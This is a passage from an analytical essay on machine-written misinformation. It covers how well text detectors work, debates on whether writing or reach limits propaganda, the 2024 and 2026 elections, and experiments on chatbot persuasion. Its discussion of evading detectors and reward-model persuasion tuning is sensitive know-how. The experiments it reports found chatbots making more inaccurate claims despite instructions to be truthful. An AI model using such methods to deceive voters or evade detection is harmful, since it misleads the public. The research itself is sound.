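Accuracy fell by about 15 per cent for passages of 500 characters, roughly a long paragraph and still longer than many social media posts.

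The detector that OpenAI released in November was much better. OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions, as BERT does. The resulting detector identified the full GPT-2's text with about 95 per cent accuracy. RoBERTa consistently did better than a GPT-2 of equal capacity trained for the same job. *Release Strategies* notes that this partly contradicts the claim that the best defence against a generator is the generator itself. The RoBERTa networks were also only a twelfth to a quarter of the size of the full GPT-2.

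The result weakens Zellers's third reason. OpenAI's detector needed a great deal of GPT-2's output but did not need to contain GPT-2, so a developer can release samples and keep the weights. However, a detector trained on one kind of sample can fail badly on another. When OpenAI trained RoBERTa only on text generated by choosing each word from the 40 most likely, it scored 99 per cent on similar text but about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, on text the same generator produced without that restriction. Training on nucleus samples instead gave scores between 94 and 97 per cent across all three sampling methods. Defenders who have only a published collection depend on its publisher to include the right kinds of samples, whereas access to the generator lets them produce any that are missing.

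OpenAI did not consider 95 per cent accuracy good enough for a detector to work alone. In August, it had estimated that a deployed system would probably need between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent. If a platform checked a million articles, 1 per cent of them machine-written, with a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds, it would flag 9,500 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. About five flags in six would be false. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about one in eleven would be.

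A weak detector can still be useful against a network of accounts. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover recognised only a small share of the propaganda from their fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, but almost never mislabelled human writing. If such a detector flags even 1 or 2 per cent of a network's posts, an investigator has reason to suspect that the network uses a generator. OpenAI also expected platforms to keep relying on metadata that doesn't depend on who or what wrote the text, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

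Publishing a detector also carries a risk, as OpenAI acknowledged. An adversary can generate several versions of a message, test them privately and post only those that pass. Zellers and colleagues tried a related method, generating many articles and selecting among them, and found that it worked poorly at Grover's full article length. Short posts give a detector less text to analyze and can probably evade it more easily.

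### Whether defenders need the attacker's own generator

Grover's 92 per cent accuracy depended on having 5,000 articles from the exact generator that the adversary would use. When Zellers and colleagues gave the detector between 16 and 256 articles by Grover-Mega and made up the rest with articles by the smaller Grover-Large, accuracy was around 78 per cent. Without the substitutes it stayed near 50. The substitutes therefore helped a great deal, but accuracy was still about 14 points lower, even though Grover-Large had trained on the same news as Grover-Mega. A real attacker's model might be much less similar. Even fine-tuning the generator can lower accuracy, as when one of OpenAI's early detectors fell from the mid-80s to 76 per cent after GPT-2 was trained on Amazon reviews.

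Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tested this more widely. They trained a detector on the output of each of many generators and tested it on the output of the others. No detector worked on all of them, but those trained on a medium-sized model usually also worked on the larger version of the same model. A developer could apparently help defenders by publishing a medium-sized model and withholding the largest.

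Other detectors need no training examples. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, replaced a few words of a passage at a time and asked an unrelated language model how probable each altered version was. Their score was

d(x) = log P(x) − average of log P(altered versions of x)

A generator tends to pick words that language models rate as probable, so changing them usually makes the passage less probable, which gives a high score. Human word choices follow a model's probabilities less closely, so changing them affects the passage's probability less.

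The researchers rated each detector by the chance that it would score a random machine passage above a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On text from ChatGPT, a 125-million-parameter model reached 0.81, while a 6.7-billion-parameter model from the same family reached only 0.58. Large models gave high scores only to text from models of similar size, while small ones gave high scores to nearly all machine text. Bigger detectors did better in the Grover study, but those had been trained on labelled examples, unlike these.

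A score of 0.81 is far too low for a platform to act on without other evidence. The finding still matters to the dispute over release because the useful model was small, old and already public. Defenders need some published generators, but there is much less evidence that they need each new and more powerful one.

### Whether verifiers can keep pace

The Grover experiments also imply that attackers and defenders each gain by having a larger model than the other. Accuracy fell below 81 per cent when the generator was at least one size larger than the Grover model trained to detect it, and rose above 98 per cent when the detector was larger. OpenAI found the same pattern when it varied the text used to train its detectors. Those trained on text from a large GPT-2 worked well on text from smaller versions, but those trained on text from small versions did worse on text from large ones.

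This favours whoever can afford the biggest model, which is unlikely to be a newspaper or a university. A platform would also have to run its detector on everything its users post, while the adversary pays only for the text it generates. RoBERTa successfully detected text from a much larger GPT-2, so a defender can sometimes use a small detector if it has plenty of the large model's output. But OpenAI expected detection to get harder as generators grew.

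### Whether machine-written means false

Zellers and colleagues defined the verifier's task as telling real news from fake, but their experiment tested whether it could tell human writing from machine writing. A third NeurIPS referee complained that the paper blurred the two, since a machine can write a truthful summary and people can write lies.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether Grover's detector could tell true machine-generated text from false. They had Grover answer questions about CNN stories, sorted the answers by hand into true and false, and attached them to the articles. They then fine-tuned Grover-Mega to pick out the false ones. It scored 71 per cent, but false answers tended to be longer, and a simple program that looked only at length scored 56 per cent. On short false answers, Grover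 scored 62 per cent.

In a second experiment, they reversed the meaning of some statements in New York Times articles by adding or deleting words such as "not". The detector scored 53 per cent, barely above chance, with two changes per article, and 65 per cent with ten.

The same detector was excellent at recognising machine writing. After fine-tuning, it could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether an otherwise human article ended in a single machine-written sentence. It failed to distinguish true text from false because a generator's style doesn't change when its statements are false. People's wording often reveals when they are lying, and Schuster and colleagues concluded that a lie from a generator might therefore be harder to detect than one written by a person. Looking things up did help. A volunteer who could consult outside sources scored 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while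 another who judged the answers from the text alone scored 0.68, slightly worse than the detector.

When few people used text generators, machine origin might have been a fair warning sign. Now that more than a billion people use them, it is very weak evidence of whether a news article is true. It is better evidence of impersonation, where the deception is about who wrote the text. If a thousand comments presented as the work of independent citizens all came from one program, the officials reading them would want to know, whether or not the comments were accurate. But some real citizens now use a generator to help them write, so machine origin alone doesn't prove impersonation.

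Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues were more guarded about this on their project page, *Grover* (2019), than in their paper. On the page, they warn that the detector might do worse in practice than in experiments, and that a strong detector of this kind will also be a strong generator.

### What would have to be true

The case for release combines five claims that evidence can check separately:

1. Attackers gain little from publication. This would be true if those with most to gain already had a generator as good, and false if investigators found operators relying on published weights because they had no other good option.
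2. Published weights give defenders something that samples or a hosted model would not. Researchers can test this by building detectors with each kind of access and comparing them.
3. The resulting detectors work on text that real attackers produce, including short posts and the output of fine-tuned models, with very few false alarms.
4. Platforms, newsrooms or investigators use those detectors.
5. Knowing that a machine wrote a text helps somebody to stop a deception.

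If any of the last four is false, publication gives defenders no advantage in detection to set against whatever it gives attackers.

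## The case that reaching readers, not writing, limits misinformation

Sceptics reject the assumption that more false text would leave more people deceived. Both the people who feared GPT-2 and those who wanted it published so that they could build detectors had made this assumption. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote, and concluded that forecasters had overestimated the influence of generative AI (programs that produce text, images, audio or video).

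They had made much the same argument in 2023 with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, so they were not just explaining a quiet year in hindsight. When Meta published the weights of its text generator LLaMA that same year, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also predicted that no tidal wave of misinformation would follow. They later argued that generators make false stories easier to produce but not to distribute. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared their prediction with the record of 2024.

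### From a false post to a changed mind

A false post changes an election only if somebody sees it, believes it and votes differently as a result. If an operator publishes N posts, each post gets r readers on average, and a share b of those readings changes a mind, then

minds changed = N × r × b

Suppose an operator publishes 10,000 posts with 20 readers each, and one reading in a thousand changes a mind. The posts change 200 minds. With a text generator, the operator publishes 100,000 posts instead. If each still gets 20 readers, they change 2,000 minds. But if the posts compete for the same readers, each gets two, and the total stays at 200.

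Simon and Altay think the second outcome is closer to the truth. The internet already holds far more false content than anybody reads, and making more takes no skill, because anyone can put a new caption on an old photograph or say something untrue. Old lies can also be reused. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, told Hendrix (*How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, 2026) that the same claims about rigged machines and mail ballots return at every election because people respond to what they have heard before. These claims are so predictable that Brouard and Harper (*Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms*, 2026) could describe in October the ones voters were likely to see.

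Readers' time, by contrast, is limited, and a political post competes with entertainment as well as with other politics. Most people who read false stories went looking for them. Simon and Altay cite a review by Budak and colleagues, which found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low overall and concentrated in a narrow, strongly motivated fringe. People who dislike vaccines, for instance, visit vaccine-sceptical websites much more often than others do, although everyone has access to those sites. Additional false stories therefore mainly reach people who already agree with them and already have plenty to read. This pattern fits the Internet Research Agency's posts on Twitter in 2016, most of which went to one per cent of users.

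Most people also get their news from a few sources they know, and discount the rest. A generator can improve the wording of a claim but not the reputation of whoever posts it. Simon and Altay argue in *Generative AI and elections* that a poor video from an old phone, shared by the BBC, will have far more influence than a high-quality video shared by an ordinary user. They concede that easily produced, polished content helps liars more than newsrooms, since a newsroom has a reputation to lose, but they don't think a lack of polish was what held lies back.

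They also argue that tailoring a message to one voter requires accurate, recent information about that voter. Large parties in some countries have this information, but small groups usually do not, and making text easier to produce does not provide it.

Musser estimates that a generator cuts the cost of writing propaganda by about two-thirds. If the sceptics are right that the difficulty of reaching readers is what limits misinformation, propagandists could save that money without reaching any more people.

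### How little mass persuasion achieves

Reach alone would not be enough, because messages also have little effect on the people who receive them. The evidence comes mainly from political campaigns, which buy the audiences that a covert propagandist lacks. American campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements in the 2024 presidential election. Simon and Altay rely on several field experiments, in which researchers randomly choose which real voters receive a campaign's messages and compare them with voters who do not.

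Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. They then ran nine experiments on personal contact, such as visits from canvassers. These provided about ten times as much statistical evidence on that method as earlier research had, and the average effect was again zero.

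Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether persistence helps. Their experiment exposed 1,711,547 persuadable voters to an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, or about three a day. The campaign's effect on turnout differed slightly between kinds of voter. The researchers could detect this difference only because the experiment was so large, and they described it as much smaller than commentators often assume.

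Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They found no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, opinions of the candidates or belief that the election was legitimate.

In a meta-analysis covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, people were good at telling false news from true, and they erred more often by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. Simon and Altay use this finding to answer the objection that false stories work differently from advertisements because people are easy to fool. In laboratory studies, repeating a claim makes people more likely to believe it, but not when they distrust the source. When researchers repeatedly showed people false statements by Donald Trump, Republicans came to believe them more and Democrats believed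 them less.

These experiments are the sceptics' best evidence, because the samples are large and random assignment rules out most other explanations. They are less informative about covert deception, such as a fake neighbour in a local discussion group, because people who see an advertisement know that somebody wants their vote. Voters in American general elections have also already heard most of the arguments from both sides, so the experiments measure the effect of one more message. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a similar limit, writing that their analysis may apply best to polarised countries where the main parties can reach voters about equally well.

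### Seventy-eight cases from 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. Most of the attention that year went to deepfakes, realistic synthetic images, recordings or videos of events that never happened.

Kapoor and Narayanan first sorted the 78 cases by intent. They counted a fabricated recording of a candidate as deceptive, but not a parody, a speech that a candidate openly used AI to translate, or a chatbot's mistake about voting. Of the 78 cases, 39 were not deceptive; Kapoor and Narayanan had at first written that most were not, and later corrected this to half. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

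For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they then estimated what it would have cost to make the same content without AI, by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. In the best-known case, a phone message in a clone of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Because every recipient heard the same recording, a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued false claims about the American election, found seven times as many "cheap fakes" made without AI, such as slowed-down or miscaptioned footage, as AI-generated items.

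The review is good evidence that AI was unnecessary for the deceptions that became famous in 2024. It is weaker evidence about harm, because Kapoor and Narayanan classified each case by what its maker intended, not by its effect on the audience, so a chatbot that sends voters to the wrong polling station counts as non-deceptive.

It is also weak evidence about text, which the sample mostly leaves out. Journalists notice a fake video of a president, but a machine-written comment looks like any other, so a database of known cases will rarely include it. The finding about cost applies to a single false post, which a person could always write for well under a dollar, but not to small groups that need thousands of different comments or foreign operators who lack fluent writers. The cost argument for text was strongest in those cases.

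### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI much more heavily in the November 2026 midterm elections than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 AI-made political advertisements by early September, up from 33 in May. By mid-October, advertisers had spent at least $137 million on 220 of them, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put total spending at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the advertisements. More than 70 per cent of the AI campaign videos in a count described in Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*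 (2026) did not disclose the use of AI.

These sums are what campaigns paid to show the advertisements, so they support the sceptics in one respect. AI may have made a video almost free to produce, but campaigns still had to pay to reach viewers. The October figures average more than $600,000 per advertisement.

The advertisements don't seem to have achieved much. Republicans lost both houses of Congress. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas. Some Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use the technology. These results are consistent with the field experiments, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because nobody assigned the advertisements to voters at random, and Republicans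 might have done even worse without them.

False claims about the voting itself fit the sceptics' account more closely. Open Measures' *After the Vote*, a review by a company that monitors social media, describes thousands of accounts spreading claims of fraud on election day, many of them based on real power cuts and faulty machines. The claims lost much of their force after President Trump told reporters that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. Rumours were plentiful both before and after he spoke, so supply cannot explain the change. Trump later posted doubts about the voting machines, which excited some activists but did not spread widely. This suggests that a famous source isn't always enough to make a claim spread either.

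The Wesleyan researchers found AI advertisements by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for artificial visuals. These methods would miss an advertisement filmed with real people from a machine-written script. The 2026 figures therefore mostly cover video, as the 2024 database did. They do not measure how many posts, comments or articles came from text generators.

### Where writing can buy an audience

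Sceptics treat producing misinformation and distributing it as separate problems, and think that AI helps only with production. Two cases from the autumn of 2026 suggest that the problems are less separate than sceptics think.

On 20 October a video that falsely accused Talarico of misconduct drew more than 850,000 views in a day before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a group linked to Russia. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to people who asked about it. Jessica Brandt, a former American intelligence official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that AI has become a way to distribute misinformation as well as produce it. A chatbot's answer can carry more authority than a stranger's post, and chatbots are most likely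 to repeat a new lie in its first hours, before anyone has published a rebuttal.

In the other case, Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Ahmed (2026) writes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that some outlets published the stories because the writing seemed authentic. Fluent prose gave the operatives access to the outlets' existing readers and some of the trust those readers had in the outlets.

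The sceptics have reasonable answers to both. Russian operatives placed articles under a false name on real American news sites in 2016, without a text generator, so the method is old even if it is now cheaper. Most Americans were not asking chatbots about the election, and Talarico won. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8 per cent of adults reported asking them. But the Iranian case is an exception to the claim that better writing does not improve reach, and how much it matters depends on how many people read the stories.

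### Other objections

The databases contain only what somebody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the small number of known deepfakes could mean either that the problem was small or that many entries were missing. They point out that the German Marshall Fund's list had a similar count, 133, over a longer period. This is only mildly reassuring, because two lists built from public reports will tend to miss the same things. American monitoring also got worse before the midterms. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. The sceptics can reply that an operation large enough to change a national election would be hard to miss. That is more convincing for one viral story than for thousands of private conversations that each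 look ordinary.

Precautions may also partly explain the calm in 2024. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, and that Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering many election questions. If those measures worked, 2024 is weak evidence of what would happen without them. But the laws mostly concerned disclosure, and neither the laws nor the chatbot restrictions would have stopped someone from running an open-weight model on their own computer.

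Even when the average effect is near zero, the effect on a few people can be larger. Simon and Altay grant that AI content might matter more where little other information circulates, as in a minor local race or the first hours of a breaking story. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* warns about last-minute messages that discourage people from voting and leave no time for correction. A small effect can also decide a close contest. A campaign that changed the votes of one person in a thousand among 1.7 million would move 1,700 votes, but most experiments could not detect an effect that small.

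Some harms do not require anyone to believe the fake. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor says that a voter may keep a bad feeling about a politician after recognising that a damaging video is synthetic. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor, worries more that politicians will dismiss real recordings as fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan also consider this danger serious, but separate from misinformation. It probably arises less often with text, since a written quotation was never strong proof that the person quoted had said it.

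The text generators of 2024 were also much weaker than those of late 2026. If quality was never the constraint, as the sceptics hold, the improvement should make little difference to posts or articles. It could make a large difference to conversation, which none of the advertising experiments tested. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with text generators have changed people's opinions in experiments, but note that the researchers paid the participants to take part. Outside the laboratory, someone has to start the conversation and keep it going. Three presidential candidates offered voters chatbot versions of themselves during the 2024 campaign, and the Social Science Research Council reports that none of the three succeeded, despite plenty of press coverage. However, they were minor candidates who would almost certainly have lost anyway.

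### What would refute either side

The sceptics' argument would fail if machine-written messages had large effects on people who were free to ignore them. The clearest test would be a field experiment like the one with 754 advertisements, but using conversational agents that contacted voters in their ordinary feeds, and measuring actual votes or turnout. A shift of several percentage points that lasted until election day would be far larger than campaigns have achieved. The argument would also fail if operators with no audience repeatedly built large ones through the volume or quality of machine text, without buying advertisements or relying on a trusted outlet's readers.

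Those who think easily produced text is dangerous also need a prediction that could prove false. Another election with little detected machine-written misinformation will not settle the question if they can say that the important cases went undetected. A random sample of what ordinary users actually saw would avoid this problem because it would not depend on journalists noticing a fake. If such samples showed people reading no more false content in 2026 than before text generators became common, any increase in the amount produced would not have reached them. And if investigators compared operations with and without generators and found that both drew equally small audiences, the generators would have saved the operators money without deceiving more people.

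## How far machine-written text misleads and persuades readers in experiments

Researchers have tested whether machine-written text can pass as human, seem credible, change what readers believe, and change what they do. Success at one does not guarantee success at another, though people often conflate these effects in public debate. A reader can be certain that a person wrote an article and still think it false. Someone who knows she is arguing with a chatbot may change her mind anyway, but not act on her new belief.

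### Passing as human and seeming credible

Kreps and colleagues, at Cornell University, had three sizes of GPT-2 generate news articles from a sentence in a New York Times story, then asked people how credible the best ones were. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, report average scores of 6.65 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.93 for the full model. OpenAI's staged release, which held back the full model longest, therefore denied propagandists very little extra credibility, at least if they were willing to pick out the best samples. A bigger model would probably have helped them mainly by producing fewer bad drafts.

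Williams and colleagues tested whether such text passes as human. They had 13 models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, write the parts of an invented British disinformation campaign: news articles, account biographies, posts and replies. Some of the material accused a member of parliament of misusing campaign funds, and some gave a false date for local elections. Another research team wrote human versions. Each of 2,340 participants judged items from one model mixed with an equal number of human ones.

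For nine of the 13 models, participants mistook the machine text for human writing more than half the time. Llama 3's text passed as human 62 per cent of the time and Gemini 1.0 Pro's 59 per cent, both more often than the human writers' text. Most models did worst on the false election date, which called for local detail. Refusals also lowered some scores because they are easy to recognise as machine-written, but they were rare. In a separate test with 2,200 prompts, only three of the models explicitly refused more than a tenth of the requests for either kind of material.

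These scores matter for impersonation, but they don't show that anyone believed the content. Williams and colleagues also describe an experiment by Spitale and colleagues, in which 697 people could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. They recognised false tweets almost equally well, scoring 0.89 on GPT-3's and 0.92 on those written by people.

A chatbot does not always need to pass as human to persuade people. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The chatbot told some participants that it was a person and others that it was an AI, and it changed both groups' opinions equally.

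### One article, or many similar posts

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared articles written by GPT-3 with the work of real propagandists. They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples, then had it write three versions. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the six topics. Their opinions on the other four served as the control.

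| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with its main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from a prompt in better English | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles from the better prompt | 52.7% |

A little human editing closed the small gap between GPT-3 and the propagandists. Sixteen of the 18 unselected articles (89 per cent) made the intended claim, far above the roughly 25 per cent at which Musser's propagandist starts to save money. The last row overstates how well GPT-3 would do in practice, because the researchers identified the best articles from the respondents' own reactions. A propagandist would have to guess which articles would work or pay to test them.

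The jump from 24 per cent to well over 40 is less alarming given that some of the claims were obscure, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Most respondents had probably never considered the matter, and they answered straight after reading an article about it. Comparing GPT-3 with the propagandists is more informative than comparing it with reading nothing, because both sets of articles had the same advantages. Generated messages can also shift opinion on familiar subjects. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports such shifts on policies including an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax, in three experiments with 4,829 participants.

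Some people fear that one operator could imitate a crowd, which experiments with single articles do not test. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this imitation with 1,200 participants in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They collected posts that accounts had copied word for word in two American campaigns, #StopTheSteal and #Plandemic, and had ChatGPT paraphrase them. Participants saw the identical posts, the paraphrases or control posts.

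Neither identical posts nor paraphrases significantly raised belief in the claims across the whole sample. Paraphrases raised participants' sense of how widely other people accepted the campaign's story by 1.7 points (95 per cent interval 0.2 to 3.2). Identical posts raised it by 1.2 points, which was not significant. The difference between the two effects was not significant either, so the experiment does not establish that varied wording creates more false consensus than copying. Participants who saw identical posts became less willing to share them than the control group, while those who saw paraphrases did not clearly change. Most participants already disbelieved both stories, which makes this a hard test of persuasion. An unplanned analysis found that paraphrases raised belief in the exact claims more among Republicans than among Democrats.

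### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments tested conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model told to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers calculated

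effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

The control group had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points may mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, but it does not mean that a tenth of the participants changed sides.

In British experiments, reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 7 points, and talking with the same model moved it by about 10. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but the British experiments were much larger and could easily detect a three-point difference.

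Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another.

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the model's original training | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| A reward model that chose the replies of open-weight Llama models | 2.3 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

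Post-training is the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. At a rate of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing, a developer would need roughly 160 times as much computing to get the same gain from scale alone.

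The researchers also designed post-training specifically for persuasion. Their first method fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, and it made no significant difference. The second used a reward model, a program that scores possible replies:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each participant had moved.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation so far.
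3. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant received the one with the highest predicted effect.

Post-training raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August version of GPT-4o. Across the experiments, post-training raised persuasion by up to 51 per cent.

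I think this result matters for the dispute over open weights, but it doesn't show that a hobbyist could do the same. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Somebody who wanted to avoid OpenAI's supervision would have to replace GPT-4o with another model and pay for the conversations. The gain was also much smaller, 0.6 points on average, for models that a large developer had already post-trained.

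Prompting needs no training. The researchers gave each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values or supplying facts. The factual prompt had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, a gain of 27 per cent. The prompt based on moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

Personalisation did little to increase persuasion, even when the researchers trained models on participants' ages, politics and stated reasons. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) points out that tailoring depends on different groups responding differently to the same message, and researchers disagree about whether they do. A chatbot also learns a good deal about people from their replies, so a profile probably adds less to a conversation than to an advertisement. But Argyle and colleagues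 also found no clear benefit from tailoring. Tailoring has some of the weakest experimental support of all the ways generators were supposed to help propagandists.

The successful changes all led models to make more factual claims. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under the factual prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. This helps explain why post-training and prompting increased persuasion more than personalisation did, because the first two changed how much evidence participants received, or seemed to receive.

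### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings of a sample were close to those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. The share was lower for the most persuasive combinations. Only 62 per cent of the March GPT-4o's claims were accurate under the factual prompt, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by about 2 percentage points, and the newer post-training of GPT-4o lowered its accuracy by 12.5 points.

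The evidence suggests that lies do not persuade better than facts. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. An expert's comment published by Science Media Centre Spain also stresses the distinction between falsehood and persuasiveness. Falsehood looks more like a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of well-supported ones.

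Optimising a chatbot for persuasion can produce many inaccurate claims as a by-product. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate, in the average condition. This is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

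*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates in conversations about American, Canadian and Polish elections. They did so despite instructions to be truthful, according to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025). *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

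Checking each claim would not make such a chatbot harmless. David Rand, a senior author of both the British and the election studies, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

### Newer models and expert opponents

In a 2025 study, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Three of them (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, with seven newer models and 19,145 participants. Conversations with the chatbots raised support for in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video by a human advocate. The video lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation had seven turns, so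 some of the advantage may come from the time people spent on the subject.

This study only partly confirmed the British findings about prompts. Telling the models to rely on facts slightly increased the effects of Claude and Grok but cut GPT-4.1's from 17 percentage points to 13.

People who can reply are a harder comparison for models than advertisements are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in live typed conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

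| Persuader | Effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. But the AI only tied with the debaters once the researchers made it write messages of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before each reply, as the debaters did. Without these limits, it replied in under a second with nearly 300 words.

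The limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. This is better evidence that claims matter than the 2025 correlations, because the researchers deliberately changed how much the AI could write. It is still not conclusive, since shorter messages also leave less room for explanation. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its statements that were inaccurate.

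### How long the effects last

A change of opinion affects an election only if it lasts until people vote. In the 2025 British experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the first tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, but the increase was down to about 5 points after five weeks.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants from the contest with debaters and canvassers again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Politeness to the researchers is unlikely to explain an effect that lasts for months after one short conversation. But the remaining effect was only about a seventh of the original, so a campaign would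 need to reach people shortly before they voted, or return to them repeatedly.

### From opinions to actions

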